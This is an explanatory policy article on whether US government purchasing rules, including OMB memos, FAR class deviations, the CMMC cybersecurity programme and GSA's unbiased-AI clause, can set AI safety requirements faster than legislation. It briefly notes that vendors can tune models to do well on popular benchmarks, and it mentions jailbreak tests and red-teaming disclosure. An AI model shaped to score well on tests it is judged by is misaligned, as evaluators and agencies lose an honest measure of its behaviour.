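# Government purchasing rules as a faster way to set AI safety requirements

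## How purchasing rules work and why they are thought faster than laws

Procurement is the process by which a government buys goods and services, from stating a need to managing the resulting contract. Federal agencies in the United States award more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Companies that want these contracts must meet their conditions, which can cover much more than price and delivery. Some analysts therefore propose using the conditions to make AI companies test their systems, disclose how they work or limit what they do. They argue that a government can change what it buys, and on what terms, faster than it can pass a law. Since 2024 the federal government has tried something similar through White House memos, contract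 terms on model behaviour and data, and a Pentagon demand for "any lawful use" of the models it buys.

### The instruments

A requirement can reach a federal contract by at least five routes. One is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Another is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to run themselves. A third is a class deviation, an authorised departure from an agency's acquisition regulation for a whole class of contracts, which the agency can use before any formal rulemaking.

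| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Anyone the text covers, including companies that sell nothing to the government | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| FAR rule | The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA, jointly | Agencies, and companies through the clauses in their contracts | The same agencies by a new rule, Congress, or a court |
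| OMB memo | The director of OMB | Federal agencies only | OMB, unless a statute requires the memo |
| Class deviation | The head of an agency, or an official acting for the head | That agency's contracting staff, and companies through their contracts | The same agency |
| Term in one contract | A contracting officer and a company | Those two parties | The two parties together; the government can usually also end the contract |

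Unlike a statute, a rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation has a minimum timetable. Federal law requires agencies to publish a significant purchasing rule, accept comments for at least 30 days and wait 60 days before the rule takes effect. Reading the comments and agreeing on a final text usually takes far longer. In urgent cases, agencies can skip the wait by issuing an interim rule, which takes effect before they consider public comments. The Pentagon issued an interim rule on contractor cybersecurity on 29 September 2020, and it applied to contracts awarded after 30 November.

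OMB can move at about the same pace when a president wants it to. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and OMB issued the memo it called for 150 days later, on 28 March 2024, after a round of public comment. But Congress had already ordered such a memo in a December 2020 statute, as Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird point out in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology. OMB issued the memo more than three years after that first instruction.

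Class deviations can be quicker still, and they can make large changes. After an April 2025 executive order called for a rewrite of the FAR, officials posted model text part by part, and agencies adopted it through class deviations that same year, ahead of the formal rulemaking. Adding a term to a single contract takes only as long as the negotiation, but the term applies only to that contract.

A purchasing rule can also take effect more slowly than its date suggests, because a new term does not change contracts already in force. The Pentagon's 2020 interim rule did not apply to older contracts unless someone modified them to extend their term. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* identified this gap in 2022.

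How much an agency can ask for also depends on how it buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the different routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. Most federal AI purchases go through FAR Part 12, which covers products already on the commercial market and restricts the government's power to add requirements beyond what is customary in that market. If an agency wants more, the vendor has to agree and may charge for it. AI added to an existing software licence, such as Microsoft Copilot, falls under that licence's terms. An agency that orders through a GSA schedule, a set of contracts GSA has negotiated in advance, is bound by GSA's terms and can change little.

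Of the FAR routes, Part 15 gives an agency the most room to bargain, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. Other Transactions (OTs), which are agreements outside the FAR, leave nearly everything to negotiation, and both the government and the company can use that freedom. Apart from OTs, the quick ways to buy AI give the agency the least say over the terms.

### How fast legislatures have moved

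Congress has moved slowly, and by the start of December 2026 it had passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. That month, the publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later.

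California took only 265 days to pass SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers whether or not they sell anything to the state.

That count slightly understates how long the legislature took. The first version of SB 53 was much narrower, and Wiener added the main duties on developers in the summer. He had also introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required safety testing before release, but Newsom vetoed it that September. Nearly 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Still, the difference between OMB's 150 days and SB 53's 265 was less than four months, and the OMB memo bound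 only agencies.

### The argument and what it needs

Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian made the case for purchasing in February 2021, in Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*. They reasoned that Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all hold federal contracts, so better purchasing standards might push the largest vendors towards better practices generally. Doty took the idea to cities and states in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Polsky and Doty's *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024). Schoemaker argued the federal version in the CSET paper. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put procurement alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as ways to govern AI through markets. Most of these authors lean on the size of the customer more than on the calendar,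 but their reasoning and the claim about speed fit together as three premises:

1. The executive can set purchasing terms without waiting for Congress.
2. Companies accept the terms because they want the sale.
3. Companies would rather build one product than two, so what they do for the government reaches their other customers.

If all three hold, a safety requirement spreads through the market and no legislature has to vote on it.

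The first premise is true of every instrument in the table except the statute. But these instruments still need an administration that wants the requirement and a later one that keeps it. In 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced its 2024 AI memos as easily as it had written them.

The second premise holds only if the sale is worth more to the company than the terms cost it. The relevant figure is what the government spends on AI, not the total federal spending that advocates usually cite. Schoemaker puts AI spending at $3.3 billion for 2022, under half a percent of the $760 billion total, and Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues put it at a little over $2 billion for that fiscal year. Spending has grown since. In 2025 the Pentagon signed OTs worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Washington Technology. That is a substantial sum, but a company with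 large commercial sales could give it up if the terms were bad enough.

Smaller buyers have less bargaining power, and a buyer of any size has little if it cannot do without the product or will not walk away from the deal. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) describes seven years leading a San Antonio team that ran nearly 30 pilots of AI products. When the team wrote responsible-AI requirements into the city's larger purchases, it found that the city lacked the market power to make them work. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that was comparing bids for translation software and asked a vendor how accurate its product was, and the vendor answered that the figure was proprietary. Agencies can respond by pooling their demand. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 local, county and state agencies led by San José, has written common contract clauses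 for its members to use.

The third premise is probably the weakest. Polsky and Doty state without qualification that firms "cannot sell different products to different jurisdictions", but whether that is true depends on what the requirement covers. A rule about how a company trains or tests its underlying model would affect everyone who uses the model, while a rule about where government data is stored, or what the vendor reports to a contracting officer, can be limited to a government edition. Royall mentions that both Anthropic and OpenAI had released models tailored for government use.

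### The cybersecurity precedent

Cybersecurity is the example advocates cite most, and it has run long enough to test their premises. It began with a statute, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for federal information systems, including those run by contractors. The Pentagon then used contract clauses to apply a NIST standard with 110 requirements, SP 800-171, to companies holding controlled unclassified information (government information that is sensitive but not secret). Schoemaker dates the duty on suppliers to 2016 and says it became mandatory by 2017. Contractors also had to include the clause in relevant subcontracts, a duty lawyers call flow-down.

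At first the Pentagon relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. The clause required them to report cyber incidents, and they reported 248 between March 2015 and June 2018, according to the National Defense Industrial Association's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). Those reports led the defence secretary to ask for an audit. The inspector general picked 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts that auditors could evaluate. The resulting report, *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), found that contractors were not applying the standard consistently. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists common failings, which included not using such basic measures as multifactor authentication and strong passwords.

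Nine companies is a small sample, but later evidence supports the finding. Schoemaker cites a 2022 Pentagon report on audits of 117 suppliers, which found hundreds of unmet requirements, and a survey of 300 defence suppliers from the same year. In the survey, 70 percent claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but 13 percent met the minimum. The inspector general's 2022 audit of academic and research contractors found similar gaps. Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Contractors Not Doing Enough to Protect CUI, Auditor Says* reports that the audit attributed these gaps to government contracting officers, who had not checked whether contractors complied.

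The Pentagon responded by assigning confidence levels to security assessments. A supplier's self-assessment received low confidence, a government review of its security plan received medium, and an on-site inspection received high. The Pentagon also proposed the much stricter Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require a supplier to be inspected by private assessors and certified before it could win a contract.

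Industry and some officials objected. Frank Kendall, soon to become Air Force secretary, wrote that the government should decide who is qualified to bid. After receiving some 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Certification would still cost each company about $37,000 a year, according to the draft rule that Schoemaker describes, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference is $1.8 billion a year.

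The rulemaking was slow. CMMC was largely on hold from 2022 through much of 2024 while the Pentagon finished the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. The programme became final in October 2024, and Phase I, which requires only self-assessment, reached contracts on 10 November 2025. Phase II was to require outside assessors for roughly 80,000 companies a year later.

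The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, before it had started. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens", which it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Small Business Administration had estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported. That is sixteen times the draft rule's figure, but the draft rule left out the cost of putting the security measures in place, which may explain much of the gap.

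The CMMC programme also had practical problems. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, found about 100 assessors at work, while experts thought the programme needed thousands. In a 2025 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1 percent of defence contractors felt fully prepared, according to Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*.

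Ten years after the first requirement, and nine after it became mandatory, most contractors still attest to their own compliance, with government assessors checking a selection. They must still protect the information. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues explain in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) that a memo suspended the central part of the certification scheme in a day, after the scheme had taken more than five years to reach contracts. A second memo gave contracting officers instructions for contracts already under way. The Pentagon's request for comment drew over 1,100 responses, more than half of them in favour of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

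The precedent supports part of the argument. Contract clauses applied one written standard to a very large number of companies without a new statute for each change, and required incident reports revealed the problem that led to the first audit. Companies also seem to have changed their plans because of CMMC. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported that, after the pause, most respondents to a Redspin survey were still working towards the higher certification or already had it. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most companies.

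It does not support the claim that purchasing gets a government to verified compliance quickly. SB 53's 265 days look short by that measure, but they only count the time to a signed law, which is not verified compliance either.

The precedent is also weak support for the third premise, that requirements will spread beyond government contracts. Schoemaker writes that federal purchasing power made NIST's cybersecurity framework the "de facto standard" worldwide. That phrase comes from a NIST summary of comments on its Cybersecurity Framework. The framework is separate from SP 800-171 and voluntary for private companies, so its popularity is little evidence of what contract clauses can do. SP 800-171 itself lets a company isolate the systems that hold government information and apply the requirements only to them. This is the same split between government and commercial products that the argument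 assumes companies will avoid.

### The missing tests

Schoemaker thinks purchasing rules for AI might work better than CMMC did, and points to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which clears cloud services for government use. Under FedRAMP, a private auditor examines one product and reports to the company and the government, and the government decides whether to clear the product. CMMC tried to inspect whole companies, but an AI system usually reaches an agency as a single product, so the FedRAMP model looks like the better fit. Schoemaker would reserve audits for riskier uses.

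Auditors need a standard to check a product against. When a city buys water-treatment chemicals or emergency equipment, Royall explains, a federal agency or standards body has typically written the standard, an independent accredited laboratory has tested the product, and federal officials oversee the arrangement. Royall wrote in September 2025 that AI had no such system. Researchers have built public tests, such as Stanford's HELM leaderboards for general performance and JailbreakBench for resistance to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, but a city cannot learn from these whether a model will draft an accurate police report. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and Schoemaker says NIST would have to revise or replace it before anyone could assess a supplier against it.

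Without outside tests, agencies rely on vendors to assess their own products. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that individual agencies lack the capacity to evaluate AI vendors properly and depend on them even to find bias. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Customs and Border Protection could not explain the failure rates of a biometric system it had bought because the company said the technology was proprietary. The GovAI Coalition's clauses require a vendor to disclose its training data and performance figures, but on a standard form that the vendor fills in itself.

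This seems a more serious objection than the delays in CMMC. The Pentagon had a list of 110 requirements and a fair idea of how to check each one, and it still could not complete the checks. For AI, much of the list has not been written yet. In a defence policy law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write one part of it, a security framework for AI contractors. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* describes a framework that draws on NIST's existing security publications and covers poisoned training data, tampering and accidental leaks. Those are mostly threats to the system and its data, and a model could pass checks for all of them and still give harmful answers.

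## The 2024 White House memos and their replacement in 2025

With no outside standard to test AI products against, OMB issued two memos making each agency responsible for checking the systems it used. The first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered how agencies use AI. M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), covered what agencies had to obtain from the companies selling it. A new administration replaced both on 3 April 2025, 371 days after the first was issued and 191 days after the second.

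### M-24-10: safeguards on use

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden's executive order, and took comments until 5 December, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final memo singled out two classes of use:

- AI was *rights-impacting* if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services.
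- AI was *safety-impacting* if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

Both definitions applied to a use of AI, not to a model. A language model that summarised meetings needed no extra safeguards, but the same model became rights-impacting if an agency relied on it to decide benefit claims. OMB also listed 14 kinds of use that it presumed to be safety-impacting, such as controlling a dam, and 14 that it presumed rights-impacting, such as screening job applicants. Only an agency's chief AI officer, a post every agency had to fill, could lift the presumption. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

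Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply nine minimum practices to both classes. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system under realistic conditions, and have the results reviewed by officials who had not worked on its development. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, reassess its risks at least once a year, deal with new risks, train its operators, keep people in charge of significant decisions, and describe the system publicly in plain language.

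Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups and correct harmful disparities, then keep monitoring for discrimination. They also had to consult affected communities, notify people of adverse decisions, offer human review on appeal and, where practicable, let people opt out and deal with a human instead.

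An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the system until it complied, unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year if the agency applied before 15 October 2024. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice if the officer found that following it would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not delegate that decision, and the agency had to publish a summary of it.

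None of this covered AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices. M-24-10 also put no binding terms on vendors. Its purchasing section contained only recommendations, and agencies preparing for the December deadline could only ask vendors for voluntary help.

### M-24-18: terms for vendors

OMB signed the second memo on 24 September 2024 and released it on 3 October, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Its purpose was to ensure that contracts give agencies the access they need to test a system and explain its decisions.

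For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, contracts had to give the agency enough access and time to test the product in a real setting, or require the vendor to supply detailed results. Where feasible, the agency was to test with data the vendor had never seen, so that the vendor could not tune the product to the test. The contract could not stop the agency from disclosing how it tested or what it found. Agencies also had to consider eight kinds of documentation, including the source of the training data and performance for different demographic groups, and require whatever they needed in the contract. A contract term requiring such documentation could have helped Customs and Border Protection explain the failure rates of its biometric system.

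"To the greatest extent practicable", contracts also had to require vendors to disclose serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or on a timetable suited to the incident's severity. They were supposed to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's inputs and outputs to train commercial models.

OMB added terms for general-purpose generative AI bought for use across an agency. Vendors had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI-generated, and follow best practices for preventing harmful or illegal output. They also had to document the model's training and testing, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). OMB encouraged agencies to ask for results on nine risks, starting with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Agencies could count documents from the US AI Safety Institute, then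 the government's testing body for advanced AI, towards the documentation requirement.

These generative AI terms were the closest either memo came to addressing the safety of frontier models, but they were mostly about disclosure. OMB did not specify any test result that would disqualify a model, so an agency could receive a worrying red-teaming report and still buy the product.

The competition terms were meant to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier. Where relevant and practicable, vendors had to train agency staff, make data and models portable, grant rights to code produced under the contract and be open about prices. The memo did not cover ordinary commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

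The starting dates mattered a great deal. Rights-impacting and safety-impacting contracts had to comply by 1 December 2024, and unusually this included contracts already in force. Agencies had 29 days from the memo's release to identify them. For all other AI contracts, the memo applied to solicitations issued 180 days or more after issuance, which means from 23 March 2025. OMB rescinded it on 3 April, so it governed new solicitations in general for 11 days. (Counting from the public release gives two days.)

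Agencies usually need weeks or months to turn a solicitation into a contract, so the memo probably shaped very few contracts by this route, though it also covered renewals of existing ones. An office chatbot that no one used for decisions about rights or safety was in the group with the later start date. The red-teaming terms therefore largely did not apply until 11 days before the memo ended.

### What the 2025 memos kept and dropped

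OMB replaced the memo on use with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and the memo on purchasing with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). In a White House announcement (2025), federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Congress had required guidance on both subjects by statute, which may be why OMB rewrote the memos instead of cancelling them.

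| Requirement | 2024 memos | 2025 memos | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of use | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact | Merged |
| Presumption covers | AI that controls or "significantly influence[s]" a listed outcome | AI that serves as "a principal basis" for a listed decision | Narrowed |
| Who can lift the presumption | Chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | Weakened |
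| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Required, in less detail | Kept |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment | Merged |
| Human review on appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Required for high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept |
| Checks for disparities between groups, notice of adverse decisions, opt-out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | No equivalent duty | Dropped |
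| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and length and certified by the chief AI officer | Weakened |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer, on the same grounds | Kept |
| Access for testing | In contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI | In AI contracts generally | Widened |
| Limits on training with agency data | Recommended | Part of each agency's contracting process | Kept |
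| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours, where practicable | None | Dropped |
| Generative AI terms | Labelling, safeguards, red-teaming results | Left to later "playbooks" | Dropped |
| Protection against dependence on one vendor | Required where relevant and practicable | Required where applicable | Kept |
| American-made AI | No preference | Policy to maximise its use | Added |

Several commentators stressed how much of the 2024 memos had survived. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described the new guidance on AI use as similar to the old. The Federation of American Scientists also found similar elements, but in a "more flexible, agency-driven model". Both descriptions fit M-25-21, which kept the basic design of sorting uses by risk, applying safeguards to the riskier ones and stopping those that do not comply. The memo also still covers discrimination,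 requiring impact assessments to describe any planned measures against it and monitoring to look for violations of civil rights law.

M-25-22 departed further from its predecessor. It kept the terms that protect the government as a customer, such as portability, data rights and access for testing. But it dropped the incident reports and red-teaming results, from which the government would have learned the most about how the models behave. OMB addressed language models again in a later memo, M-26-04, but that memo was about the Unbiased AI Principles.

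The changeover also delayed the requirements. OMB gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI, so safeguards originally due in December 2024 became due on 3 April 2026. The new purchasing terms applied only to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025. M-25-22 had no interim rule, so neither purchasing memo governed new solicitations during the 180 days before that date. Unlike M-24-18, M-25-22 did not apply to existing contracts until the agency renewed or extended them.

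### What agencies did

M-24-10 required every agency to publish a compliance plan within 180 days. The Small Business Administration, for example, had posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) by early October. The memo's safeguards were in force for only 123 days before OMB replaced it, and agencies with extensions did not have to meet them in that time.

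The 2025 memo was still in force when its risk management deadline arrived. In April 2026, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most work. It filled in the compliance fields of its public AI inventory for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew four others from active use. The Labor Department also reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

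Other claims looked weaker when compared with the agencies' own inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact use but listed no appeal process for the two it kept. The Environmental Protection Agency had not finished putting the practices in place for its one deployed high-impact system.

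Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant does not obviously make decisions about anyone's rights. Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one of the few, for a document search tool that the department did not classify as high-impact.

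The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It was also using one of the most controversial high-impact systems, Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from officers' photographs of them. Because the updated inventories were not published, nobody outside government could check whether these departments had applied the safeguards. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, which leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

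The duty to stop non-compliant uses therefore had some effect, mostly where agencies were already keeping good records. Agencies reported this evidence themselves, and it covers only what they did with AI they already had. FedScoop reported no case of a vendor changing a product to satisfy the memo.

### How classification decides

Whether an AI tool is classed as "high-impact" can matter more than any single safeguard, as the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, showed in August 2026. OPM wanted agencies to use more AI in hiring, which took 87 days on average against a target of 80. Its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* described agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Its formal guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), explains when hiring tools fall outside that standard.

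OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so an agency using a program that reads job applications and recommends rejecting some of them has to decide whether the program's output is a principal basis for the decision. In OPM's view it typically is not, provided an official reads the application, checks it against the job's requirements and records a conclusion based on that evidence. The agency can then document that the use is not high-impact, and none of the seven minimum practices in M-25-21 is mandatory. If the official merely repeats the same program's reasons, the output is a principal basis and all seven apply.

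OPM concluded from this reasoning that four groups of uses are generally not high-impact: drafting job materials, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before an offer, and analysing completed hiring. But a nominal human sign-off is not enough for an exemption, laws on veterans' preference and disability access still apply, and agencies that use AI to screen résumés are supposed to check its accuracy by sampling. OPM noted that these were its own views, not official OMB determinations.

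In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can have a large influence on who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards because it does not formally make the decision. He said he had seen the same reasoning in several agencies' inventories.

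The objection seems right. Another problem is that an agency normally classifies a tool before using it, when it cannot yet tell whether officials will read the applications or just follow the recommendations. Monitoring and staff training are among the practices meant to catch such overreliance, but M-25-21 makes them optional for a tool labeled "not high-impact". The 2024 definition also depended on the phrase "a principal basis", so an agency could have reached the same conclusion then. But its chief AI officer would have had to make the determination personally, after a risk assessment, and report it to OMB.

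### Purchases that avoid review

Some AI never reaches an official who could classify it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues studied how this happens in city government in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each about how their cities buy AI, and compared the answers with purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates.

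The sample is small and not random. The researchers began with professional contacts in four cities and found the rest through introductions. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and most were in technology or innovation departments. The study is better evidence of how purchases can avoid review than of how often they do.

Cities usually require a formal process only for purchases above a certain cost, so employees can acquire cheap or free AI without one. That rule made sense for office supplies, where a low price generally meant a low risk, but a free chatbot can handle sensitive records or influence decisions about residents.

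Even when a purchase went through the formal process, staff had limited leverage over the vendor, a recurring theme in the interviews. Johnson and colleagues concluded that vendors know much more about their products than cities do and that cities need help to ask more of vendors. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they could not credibly threaten to do without a vendor. This matches Royall's experience in San Antonio.

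The researchers left comparisons between levels of government to future work, so applying their findings to federal agencies takes some inference. The finding on leverage probably applies only partly, because the federal government is a much larger customer. But the federal government also depends on vendors. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that over half of the AI tools federal agencies used came from commercial vendors.

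The gap for free tools carries over more directly from M-24-18 to M-25-22. M-24-18 defined an acquisition as a contract paid for with appropriated funds, which excluded free products, and M-25-22 applies to contracts that follow a solicitation. M-25-21 does better because it covers any AI an agency uses, regardless of cost. A free tool used for a high-impact decision still needs the safeguards, but only if someone tells the chief AI officer about it.

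## Contract terms on model behaviour and data, 2025 to 2026

The April 2025 memos left language models to later guidance. OMB issued some of it on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, in which its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put two principles into their contracts for large language models (LLMs). President Trump had set these Unbiased AI Principles 141 days earlier, in an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*:

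- *Truth-seeking*: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality*: a model should be nonpartisan, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The administration argues that agencies and the public must be able to rely on these models. Vought wants outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and even critics of the memo like the general aim, but it is difficult to decide what counts as ideology. The executive order, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma. Vought left that example out of the memo.

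### What agencies must ask for

M-26-04 works mainly through documents. An agency must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

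Developers commonly write the first three for all their customers, so the minimum requires little new. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and any training done abroad. It can also request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and details of changes a reseller has made to the model. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

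Contracts should make compliance with the principles a condition of eligibility and payment. The agency can then terminate a contract for default if the vendor breaches the principles and refuses to correct the problem, but not for a biased answer alone.

The memo does not apply to national security systems, AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, or models under a free open-source licence. Vought still encouraged agencies to follow it for national security systems, and agencies should still check open-source models before use. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

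### Vendors as their own examiners

Merve Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that these rules let vendors evaluate themselves. M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail for a model card, and an agency can accept benchmark scores from the vendor selling the model. Vendors can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. M-25-22, the general purchasing memo of April 2025, calls for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it.

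Hickok's main example is Grok, xAI's model. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belonged to a coalition that warned OMB that Grok violated the executive order, citing its conspiratorial answers and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. The model card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had imposed no such repercussions and was expanding its use of Grok. She is a party to the dispute, but Grok is the obvious test case for a neutrality rule.

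Hickok is less convincing when she says complaints go mostly to the vendor, because M-26-04 also requires each agency to set up its own process for reporting violations. She is right that the memo left existing contracts largely unchanged, since agencies only have to add the terms to them where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. That gap should shrink as older contracts end or are extended. OpenAI's first government-wide deal ran until August 2026, and xAI's 18-month deal, signed in September 2025, should end around March 2027.

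### Late and uneven implementation

M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued its instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) on 8 May, 58 days after the deadline. The Pentagon's guidance was dated 20 October, more than seven months late. Both departments may have given their staff informal advice sooner, and the duty to include the principles in new solicitations had applied since December 2025.

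The Department of Energy's contract clause requires much more than OMB's minimum. A contractor must keep a model's default answers politically neutral, test for bias, check compliance every year and correct systematic bias at its own expense. It must also give advance notice of material changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the model's answers, and describe its red-teaming if the department asks. These disclosures restore a little of the safety evidence that OMB dropped from its purchasing rules in 2025. But the department excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research.

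The Pentagon issued templates instead of a single clause. According to Harper, they include an internal form for choosing which documents to request, wording for solicitations and wording for contracts. The covering memo calls compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the language to the purchase.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause could reach much further because many agencies buy through GSA contracts. GSA published a first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026 and a second on 17 June. The final text took effect as a class deviation on 19 October, 227 days after the first draft and 453 days after the executive order.

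| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | Licence limited to the purposes of the contract | No reported change from June |
| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Ban removed | No reported change from June |
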